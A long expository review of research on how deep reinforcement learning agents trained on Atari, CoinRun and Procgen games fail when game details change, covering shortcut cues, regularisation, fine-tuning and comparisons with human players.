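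This version of Amidar was fully deterministic, and its enemies moved on a fixed schedule, so the agent could easily learn a single route. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with up to 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as much from human starts and in all the altered games. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped, and stopping training early helped slightly. At least some of the brittleness therefore came from how they trained the agent and wasn't inherent to DQN.

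### The flavours built into the games

Researchers who design their own changes to a game may pick ones that suit their argument. Using the game flavours that Atari's programmers built into the cartridges avoids this problem. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default flavours of four games and tested it on nine other flavours of those games. They used sticky actions throughout and trained each agent for 50 million frames, a quarter of the original DQN's training. They averaged each score over five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

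DQN scored 31.4 on default Freeway, 9,034 on Hero, 72.5 on Breakout and 699 on Space Invaders. In the table, "m1d0" means mode 1 at difficulty 0. The last column gives the score from repeating the best single action throughout the game.

| Flavour | What changes | Trained on the default | Trained on this flavour | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | More and faster traffic, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
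| Freeway m1d1 | The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | The game starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| Hero m2d0 | The game starts at level 10 | 33.9 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
| Breakout m12d0 | Bricks are invisible except briefly after a hit | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | The shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
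| Space Invaders m1d1 | The same, and the player's ship is wider | 140.4 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | The aliens are invisible until hit | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

Separating a failure to generalise from an increase in difficulty requires the scores of agents trained on each flavour. In Hero, the score of the agent trained on the default flavour fell by about 99% on a harder one, from 9,034 to 82. But an agent trained on the harder flavour reached only 1,425, so most of the lost points were hard to earn there even with training. In Space Invaders, agents learned the version with moving shields slightly better than the default one, so the default agent's fall from 699 to 259 on that version is a failure to generalise.

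The comparison is of very little use for Freeway's mode 1, because agents trained on it usually learned nothing and would have scored higher by just pushing the joystick up. Without those two rows, the default agents earned between 6% and 64% of what an agent trained on the flavour earned, with the highest share in Breakout with invisible bricks. The low end of this range is uncertain, because the five runs behind the 1,425 points in Hero had a standard deviation of 1,755.

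Freeway m4d0 is the clearest example of a small change causing a large drop in score. The cars look the same, and agents trained on this flavour score nearly as well as agents trained and tested on the default game. Yet the agent trained on the default lost half its score when tested on m4d0. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 4 in two ways, once as the default game with varying speeds and once as a version of the busier mode 1. The high score of agents trained on m4d0 fits the first description much better.

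They also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training. On the mode 1 flavours, scores rose at first and then fell, even though the agents were still learning the default game. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which further training improves performance only on the training task. The other three games showed no clear rise and fall.

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, extended the test to all 72 flavours of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. It trained for the standard 200 million steps. For each flavour, they compared the default agent with a specialist trained on that flavour:

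normalised score = 100 × default agent's score / specialist's score

The default agent did worse than the specialist on most flavours, but it usually kept some of its skill. It did best in Breakout, and it sometimes beat the specialists in the Timed Breakout flavours, where the ball moves as usual but the screen shows a clock instead of the score. These wins partly reflect the specialists' surprisingly poor play, but they also show that a visual change need not ruin a policy the way Gamrian and Goldberg's backgrounds did. The agent may have coped because the digits also change constantly in ordinary Breakout, so it had already learned to play with many different numbers on the screen.

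The 72 flavours combine a few changes, such as moving shields, faster bombs and invisible aliens. Rusu and colleagues could therefore use analysis of variance, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation in scores goes with each change and each combination. Nearly every change affected scores on its own, apart from zigzagging bombs in Space Invaders. Widening the player's ship, which barely changes the picture but makes bombs harder to dodge, had one of the strongest effects in that game. Combinations also mattered, so we cannot predict how an agent will cope with faster bombs and moving shields together from its scores with each alone.

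They then tried every specialist on every other flavour of its game. The default was often not the best flavour to train on. For each flavour, they also tried choosing at random among the three specialists from other flavours that did best on it. The median score with this method was over 40% of the score of that flavour's own specialist in all three games, and higher than the default agent's. The method requires testing all the candidates on the new flavour first, but it shows that an agent's brittleness depends on which version it learned first.

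The study covers far more flavours than the DQN experiment, but its agents are less representative. For each flavour, Rusu and colleagues tried many training settings with two random seeds each, and reported the three best agents. They acknowledge that this selection may bias the scores upwards. It also makes their significance tests less reliable, because the three best agents are not a random sample.

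### Can regularisation prevent the loss?

If overfitting causes the loss, methods that reduce overfitting elsewhere in machine learning might help. Farebrother and colleagues tried two of them together. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, so that the network can't depend on just a few. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters:

loss = DQN loss + λ · ‖θ‖²

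The last factor is the sum of the squared parameters, and λ, which they set to 0.0001, sets the penalty's weight. They dropped 5% of the units in the convolutional layers and 10% in the first fully connected layer.

Regularisation improved the default agents' scores on seven of the nine new flavours, including from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway m4d0 and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields. But most of these scores were still well below those of agents trained on the flavour itself. The gains in Freeway also came partly from tuning, because the researchers had chosen the regularisation strength on that game, taking into account its scores on modes 1 and 4.

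Regularisation also lowered the scores on all four default games after the same amount of training. In Breakout, this made the generalisation gap misleading. Without regularisation, DQN scored 72.5 on the default game and 43.4 with invisible bricks, a gap of 29.1. With regularisation, it scored 34.1 and 31.0, so the gap shrank to 3.1 although the agent played worse in both versions.

### A second robot

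Unlike the experiments above, which all changed the game deliberately, *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) studied a difference that nobody designed. The researchers built a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while a camera films the screen. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears, which is roughly a human reaction time. The learning algorithm resembles DQN in using a replay memory and a target network, but its network also receives a summary of the agent's recent actions.

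The agent trained on six games for six hours each. The researchers then stopped the learning and tested each policy on the same robot and on a second robot of the same design with a different joystick. Scores were lower on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The game had not changed, but small mechanical differences between the robots were apparently enough to disrupt the timing.

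This failure is milder than the collapse in Breakout, since the Pong agent still responded to the ball correctly. The agent had also trained far less than DQN did in its original evaluation. More training might have made the policy more precise, or fitted it even more closely to one robot. Because the joystick changed along with the robot, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

### What further training recovers

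A brittle policy would be less of a problem if it helped the agent learn the new version of the game. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the agent's network, which means continuing to train it on the new version, and comparing it with a fresh network trained for the same length of time.

Training A3C on ordinary Breakout first did not help it learn the altered versions, and sometimes made them harder to learn. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four ways of reusing the trained network on each altered background, ranging from retraining all of it to freezing the early layers and reinitializing the rest. They trained each for 60 million frames and averaged three runs. At best, the reused network needed as much training as a new one. On the background with the fixed rectangle, new networks reliably passed 300 points, while reused ones struggled to pass 200.

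Kansky and colleagues had found a less extreme version of the same problem in Progressive Networks, which extend A3C to reuse earlier learning by freezing the old network and connecting a new one to it. Networks trained this way on ordinary Breakout still needed a lot of further training to cope with a wall in the middle of the screen.

DQN did better when Farebrother and colleagues trained their default agents for another 50 million frames on each new flavour. The fairest comparison is with a new network trained on that flavour for 100 million frames, because the total amount of training is then equal.

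| Flavour | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned after regularised training | New network, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Hero m1d0 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 5,026.8 |
| Hero m2d0 | 92.5 | 211.0 | 323.5 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 979.7 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 799.4 | 920.0 | 906.9 |
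| Space Invaders m9d0 | 574.1 | 583.0 | 567.7 |

Without regularisation, earlier training on the default game helped on some flavours and hurt on others, most severely in Hero. With regularisation, the fine-tuned agents beat the new networks on six of the nine flavours, though only narrowly in Space Invaders. Regularisation therefore seems more useful for preparing a network to learn again than for making its existing policy robust. The researchers did not report results for new networks trained on these flavours with regularisation, so regularisation could have helped even without the earlier training. This is unlikely, because it lowered scores on all four default games.

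They also tried keeping only the early layers and resetting the later ones. Retraining the whole network usually worked better. The main exception was Hero m2d0, where keeping only the convolutional layers gave 455 points instead of 211.

The gains in Freeway's mode 1 are large because a new network rarely gets the chicken across the road and so seldom receives a reward to learn from, whereas a network that has learned the default game already tends to move up. Gamrian and Goldberg's agents had no such advantage, because a new A3C network could learn the altered Breakout without difficulty. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, but they also differ in algorithm and in how the game was changed.

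Rusu and colleagues trained their agents for only 10 million steps on each new flavour, a twentieth of what the specialists had. On most flavours, the fine-tuned agents beat both the unadapted default agents and new networks trained for the same 10 million steps. The new networks also learned quite well on many Freeway flavours, so the earlier training contributed less to good scores there than it might seem.

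On two of their games, Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning after the change of robot. Its performance dropped at the switch and then improved with practice. The improvement makes it less likely that the second robot was simply a worse machine.

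## Why does the learned play break?

A low score on an altered game shows that play has broken but not why. The agent may have learned a shortcut, relying on a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the task depends on. Training may also leave the network's response to unfamiliar screens largely to chance. There is also a more theoretical argument that an agent with limited experience should guard against its own mistakes, but standard training gives it no incentive to do so. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same failure.

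### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and an opponent controlled by the game each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can beat this opponent while largely ignoring the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 0.99. An agent can therefore usually position its paddle to return the ball by keeping it level with the opponent's. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

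The researchers noticed this because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of objects with their properties, such as position and colour, and computes relations such as the distances between them. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, which the researchers then convert into a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the same quantities. In the Pong position they examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

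Nobody can read a pixel-based network in this way, so the researchers altered the opponent instead. In one version, the opponent is invisible but plays as before. In another, called LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer shows the ball's height while the ball approaches the agent. When the opponent was invisible, the performance of pixel-based PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong fell to the level of random play, and that of DQN agents dropped similarly.

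LazyEnemy is a better test than hiding a paddle because it leaves every object on the screen and draws it as usual. Hiding a paddle changes the picture, and a few lines drawn on the background were enough to ruin A3C's play in Breakout. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran LazyEnemy on agents trained on ordinary Pong for 200 million frames. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent against the lazy opponent from the start, and it reached 18.1, so the lazy opponent isn't harder to beat.

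Some agents depended less on the opponent. IMPALA, an actor-critic method like A3C that spreads its training over many processes, fell only from 9 to 6 in the 2025 tests. Two versions of PPO that received masks marking the objects instead of the full picture fell from 18 and 19 to 12. These agents could presumably have learned to use the opponent's paddle as a cue just as easily, but whether an agent came to depend on this shortcut varied with the algorithm and the form of the input.

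Importance maps, which mark each part of the screen by how strongly it influences the network's output, had failed to reveal the problem. The maps for PPO and DQN highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that follows the ball. But a network that places its paddle mainly by the opponent's paddle could produce the same map, because the map shows how much a region matters and not how the network uses it. Watching the agent play ordinary Pong wouldn't settle the matter either, because following the ball and following the opponent's paddle hardly ever lead to different moves there.

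Once they knew the cause, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects before training their readable agent. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. This fix works only if somebody knows which object is misleading and the agent receives a list of objects.

An earlier suspicion about Breakout rests on weaker evidence. A player who clears the wall gets a second one, and the screen then differs from the start of the game only in the score. The best agents of the time scored around 450, about the value of one wall (448 points). In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) suggested that DQN had overfitted to the score digits and so could not carry its skill over to the second wall. They relied on an importance map showing that the digits influenced the network's value estimates, the same kind of evidence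 that proved misleading in Pong. They proposed training an agent without those pixels but did not report doing so. An agent was later found to be able to play Timed Breakout, where a clock replaces the score, which also counts against the idea.

A simpler explanation in the same analysis is that the agent got very little practice on the second wall because it rarely cleared the first. With only a few bricks left, it often got stuck while the ball bounced around in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

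### What training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a network only on the situations the agent visits. A reduced version of Pong shows why this matters. Suppose the agent moves up when f is positive and down when it is negative, where

f = w₁(b − p) + w₂(e − p) + w₃g

Here b is the height of the ball, p is the height of the agent's paddle, and e is the height of the opponent's paddle. The variable g is the brightness of one spot in the background, which is always 0 in training. Training can adjust only the parameters w₁, w₂ and w₃.

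If the opponent follows the ball perfectly, e equals b and the formula simplifies to (w₁ + w₂)(b − p), so only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects play. An agent with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 follows the ball, and one with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 follows the opponent, but they make the same moves and earn the same score. If the opponent instead stops at height 20 while the ball is at 70 and the agent's paddle is at 50, f is 20 for the agent that follows the ball, and its paddle moves up. For the agent that follows the opponent, f is −30 and the paddle moves away from the ball.

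The background spot can make the agent fail even if the agent has not learned a shortcut. The gradient that adjusts w₃ is proportional to g, which is zero throughout training, so w₃ keeps its random initial value. Suppose this value is −40 and somebody draws a line through the spot, which raises g to 1. The agent that follows the ball now gets f = 20 − 40 = −20 and moves the wrong way.

Real networks are more complicated. DQN's sliding filters limit how arbitrary its response to one spot can be, but the layer after them has separate weights for each place. The example also suggests one reason regularisation helped DQN on some new game flavours. An L2 penalty pulls unused parameters like w₃ towards zero.

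If training leaves much of a policy undetermined, agents that play the original game about equally well should respond differently to the same change. Freeway is a good test of this. In one version, Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, which makes crossing the road trivial, and in another they stopped the cars at the edge. The table includes three later variants of DQN: i-DQN, M-DQN and C51, which learns a distribution of returns.

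| Freeway | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 27 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| Cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 0 | 40 | 39 | 11 |

IMPALA crossed freely in one version and mostly failed in the other, while C51, M-DQN and PPO did the reverse. The networks had never encountered a stationary car in training, so their responses probably depended on arbitrary details of their parameters. A single shortcut common to all of them would be unlikely to produce opposite results.

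The number of altered pixels is a poor predictor of how far an agent's score will fall. DQN and PPO played Breakout at least as well when every brick was turned red, with DQN scoring 144 points instead of 123 and PPO 413 instead of 391. When only the paddle and the ball were turned red, both agents scored 4. The networks receive greyscale images, so the new colour changed only the brightness of their input. They evidently tolerated a new shade in the bricks but not in the paddle and ball, which they had to track most precisely.

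An agent can also learn a route when its designers hoped it would learn to navigate. Zahavy and colleagues found that a DQN agent playing Pac-Man collected the four bonus items in the corners of the maze at very specific times and in a fixed order. Such a policy works well in a maze that never changes, so training there does not penalise it.

The 2024 HackAtari study tested this kind of policy in a different maze. HackAtari is software that alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Delfosse and colleagues used it to compare PPO agents trained on the original games with agents trained on the altered versions. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

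| Altered game | Original agent, original game | Original agent, altered game | Agent trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
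| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first six rows, an agent trained on the altered game outscored the original agent there, by a wide margin in some cases and a moderate one in others, so the changes had not made the games too hard for PPO. In Ms. Pac-Man, the original agent's score fell by about four fifths in the new maze, while an agent trained in that maze scored almost as well as the original agent did in the original maze.

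Donkey Kong and Kangaroo need another explanation. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but an agent can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys, and it loses that source of points when the monkeys are removed. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the scores of 0 to the fact that the agents never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. This is a form of missing constraint, since nothing in training made the climb worthwhile. But agents trained without the dangers also scored 0, so much of the problem was finding any reward at all. Kangaroo is also partly a specification problem, because the original agent was already maximising its score without doing what the game's designers intended.

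### Uncertainty that the agent ignores

The failures so far have come from what the network happened to learn. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that aiming for the best policy in training can itself be a mistake when the training set is limited. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

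With enough practice, the robot can learn to read every map in its training set perfectly, so the best policy in training is to rely on the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it will find the otters less often than it would by looking through the windows. Ordinary training will not teach it to use the windows, because using them is always the worse choice in the training zoos.

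The task is fully observed in the usual sense, since the map contains the answer. Yet a robot that can't interpret the map reliably is in much the same position as one with no reliable map. Ghosh and colleagues express this by treating the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state. Let D be the agent's training experience, M an environment that might be the true one, and J_M(π) the expected return of policy π in M. Then

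expected test return of π = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

P(M | D) is the probability of each environment M given the training data D. It combines the evidence in D with a prior, which is an assumption about which environments were likely before training. The equation holds if the true environment is drawn from that prior. Maximising the right-hand side amounts to playing a game in which an environment is drawn for each episode and the agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. The researchers call this game an epistemic POMDP, short for partially observed Markov decision process. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from lack of experience rather than from chance in the environment.

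Hidden information changes how an agent should act. In a fully observed Markov decision process, there is always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state and needs no memory. When important information is hidden, an agent may do better by remembering what has already failed or by choosing at random.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a picture-guessing task. In each episode, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture. They trained DQN on a limited set of pictures. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step.

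Suppose, for example, that there are ten categories, the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that repeats a wrong guess forever gets a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 when its first guess is wrong, so its average return over all new pictures is −10. An agent that rules out each failed guess and tries the next most likely category makes at most nine mistakes, so its average is no worse than −0.9. If both agents recognise every training picture, they get the same training return of 0 despite this difference.

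In the experiment, an agent that worked by elimination and one that guessed at random after its first mistake both did better than DQN on new pictures, although all three had performed equally in training. Better image recognition would reduce the number of mistakes, but DQN did worse than the other two because of how it acted after making one.

This may be relevant to Atari, since DQN always responds the same way to the same four frames. If it stands still in an unfamiliar position and nothing on the screen changes, it will keep standing still. The agent in Amidar that often waited until an enemy caught it may have failed this way, though nobody tested that explanation. A3C draws its actions at random, so it would sometimes try something else, but not often if training has made one action almost certain.

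Applying the argument to altered games requires a further assumption about how likely the alterations are. The new zoos and pictures come from the same source as the training examples, so they involve no distributional shift. But an agent trained only on ordinary Breakout has no evidence about its chances of meeting a red ball or a raised paddle. Whether it should prepare for them depends entirely on the prior, and Ghosh and colleagues' equation doesn't determine which prior is right for an Atari game.

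### Is the comparison with people fair?

These failures are surprising largely because the same changes would barely trouble a person. But a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows that a ball that turns red is still a ball, while a network starts with random parameters and can learn only from the training game. One could argue that this prior knowledge makes human success an unfair standard for the agent.

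Blüml and colleagues designed the 2025 HackAtari study to measure how well people adapt, not just how well they play. They recruited volunteers online and avoided professional players, who might do well on any game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The study used 15 games with one alteration each. The researchers chose alterations they expected people to manage and that lowered most agents' scores. The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and that the analysis includes 128, but another passage gives 134.

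To compare each player with its own earlier performance, they subtracted the score of random play and calculated the relative change:

change = (altered score − original score) / |original score|

Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and rose by a large amount in 11 of those. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents did much worse after the change. Even IMPALA, the most resilient of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The table gives raw scores for eight games before and after the change.

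| Alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's figure turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Amidar, player looks like a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
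| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

These results make it hard to blame the agents' losses on the changed games being harder, but they exaggerate the human advantage. Everyone played the original version first, so part of the improvement may be practice. A group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much. Many players were also near beginners, so they had plenty of room to improve. In Pong, the human players lost by about 15 points on average before the change and by 12 after it. Their final result was only slightly better than DQN's.

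Changes in scoring also make the results harder to interpret. In Asterix, random play's score rose from 219 to 2,063 in the altered version, so adaptation can't explain all of the rise in human scores from 1,358 to 20,384. Removing the enemies from Seaquest also removes the points for shooting them. Zahavy and colleagues had found that their DQN agent mostly shot enemies in that game and never collected more than two of the six divers it needed for a rescue bonus. Such an agent may be failing to find a new way to score rather than failing to recognise the old one.

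People can also have trouble with a new layout. In Ms. Pac-Man, their score fell by about 37% by the study's formula, compared with 90% for DQN and 98% for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze. In the 2024 study, the average human score rose from 4,592 to 6,149 in a different maze, but there were as few as three players per game and the scores varied very widely.

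The human results can't fully resolve the objection about prior knowledge, because a game may be easier only for somebody who has that knowledge. The retrained PPO agents of 2024 are a better control, since they started from random parameters and still learned most of the altered games. Together, the two studies support the claim that the original policies were brittle. They support the broader comparison with human intelligence in the 2025 paper's title less strongly, because people and networks had very different experience before the test. Blüml and colleagues want agents to have more of the assumptions that people bring to a game.

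They tested one such assumption, that the world consists of objects. Their object-centred agents learned with PPO but received masks, positions or other descriptions of the objects. This helped greatly when colours changed. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, one object-centred agent scored 390, compared with 371 in the original game, while ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4. The readable decision-tree agents lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Some of the stable agents played poorly. Two of the object-centred agents kept the same score in Breakout whatever the colours, but scored only 38 and 21.

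Representing the game as objects helped much less when the rules of play changed. An agent can have every object's position and still learn only one way to earn points. In Kangaroo without its dangers and Seaquest without enemies, the object-centred agents scored 0, as did ordinary PPO.

The comparison between pixel-based agents is harder to interpret. IMPALA's average stayed above the level of an expert human across the full set of about 30 alterations, but that average leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it hides many of IMPALA's complete failures. Blüml and colleagues think network design matters more than the learning algorithm, partly because IMPALA used a larger network than the others. However, their paper describes PPO's network as the DQN design in one place and as IMPALA's in another. If PPO used IMPALA's network, its much larger losses in performance count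 against their explanation.

Blüml and colleagues also conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their tests are good evidence that the losses don't come from greater difficulty, but a lower score on an easier game doesn't show that the agent used a shortcut. In Pong, the researchers had a specific cue, an agent whose decision tree used it, and an altered opponent that removed it. For most of the other games, the only evidence is the drop in score, which could be explained just as well by outputs that training didn't constrain or by the loss of a source of points.

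## Does training on more varied games cure the brittleness?

If an agent fails because training left much of its policy undetermined, an obvious remedy is to vary the training. An agent that sees the ball against many backgrounds has to learn how to handle different backgrounds. Atari cartridges offer little such variety, so most of the experiments use games with a level generator, a program that creates a new layout from a number called the seed. Researchers train the agent on one set of seeds and test it on another. The generalisation gap is the difference between its average scores on the two sets.

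A large gap between an agent's average score on its training levels and its average on unseen levels is a sign of overfitting. Training on more levels should shrink the gap, because the agent can't memorise them all and accidental patterns even out. But the same generator produces both sets of levels, so a small gap is no evidence of how the agent would perform on levels the generator never produces.

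### How many mazes does A3C need?

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C on small grid mazes. Each maze contained two objects worth 1 point, two worth −1, and a final object worth 0.1 that ended the episode. The agent lost a point if it ran out of time, so the best possible score was 2.1. The simplest mazes were empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares.

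The table gives scores for agents with convolutional networks in these rooms. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which each object's reward had a 50% chance of switching sign. These switches were random and permanent for each maze, so an agent could score well only by memorising.

| Training mazes | Training score | Score in new mazes | Training score, arbitrary rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
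| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The gap nearly closed at 1,000 mazes and vanished at 10,000. An appendix to the study describes 100 mazes as enough, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.9. Agents needed more than 1,000 mazes when the mazes were larger and had tunnels. The training score was perfect throughout, so it couldn't be used to tell which agents had learned the task. As the last column shows, A3C memorised the arbitrary rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly.

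These results also make it less reassuring that DQN's Atari scores barely changed with sticky actions. When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes after training, even agents that had seen only 10 mazes kept their high scores. But in one new maze, such an agent picked up a nearby object and then spent the rest of the episode in the same corner. A repeated action moves an agent only a step or so from its usual route, and the networks still performed well from there. Sticky actions can therefore fail to detect an agent that has memorised its mazes loosely, even though they expose a program that replays button presses.

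The network's design mattered too. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents with convolutional networks scored 2.0 in new mazes, while those with fully connected networks scored 1.6. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole picture, which suits a game where a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger test, CoinRun, built at OpenAI. The player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without touching obstacles. Only the coin brings a reward. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. They compared DQN's three-layer convolutional design with the deeper network from IMPALA. The scores are percentages of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

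| Training levels | DQN's design, training → new levels | Gap | IMPALA's design, training → new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 → 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 → 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 → 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 → 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 → 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 → 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 → 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 → 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 → 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 → 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 → 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 → 98.3 | −0.2 |

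Training on more levels closed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels for both networks. Nearly all of the improvement with IMPALA's design came from better play on new levels, whereas about a third of the reduction with DQN's design between 100 and 16,000 levels came from worse play on the training levels, apparently because the smaller network couldn't handle so much variety equally well. An even larger version of IMPALA's network generalised better still, though further increases in size brought smaller gains.

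Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the number of training levels at 500 and tried other remedies with IMPALA's design. L2 regularisation noticeably reduced the gap, and dropout reduced it less. Scores on new levels also improved with data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Combining L2, data augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019), however, reports that adding dropout to data augmentation and weight decay (a close relative of L2 regularisation) left CoinRun agents well below the baseline on test levels.

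Making the agent's actions more random helped most, through either occasional forced random moves or a larger entropy bonus. The comparison is uneven, because these agents trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for 256 million. This doesn't contradict the maze results, because randomness can improve generalisation without curing overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also saw slightly better scores in new mazes when they trained with random starting positions or sticky actions.

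The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in mazes where they could see only the 9 by 9 squares around them and had to remember the rest. With 1,000 training mazes, the agents solved 92% of the training mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, the gap was still almost 12 percentage points, and it closed only at around 128,000.

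### Procgen and the gap in 2026

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Each game generates levels that differ in layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear. PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this happens because easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones.

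One Procgen experiment imitated Atari by starting every episode on the same level and moving the agent to the next level only when it completed the current one. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the agents did so badly that they seemed to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is a good reason to doubt that high scores in a fixed Atari game reflect a general skill, although Procgen's levels differ from one another more than successive Breakout screens do.

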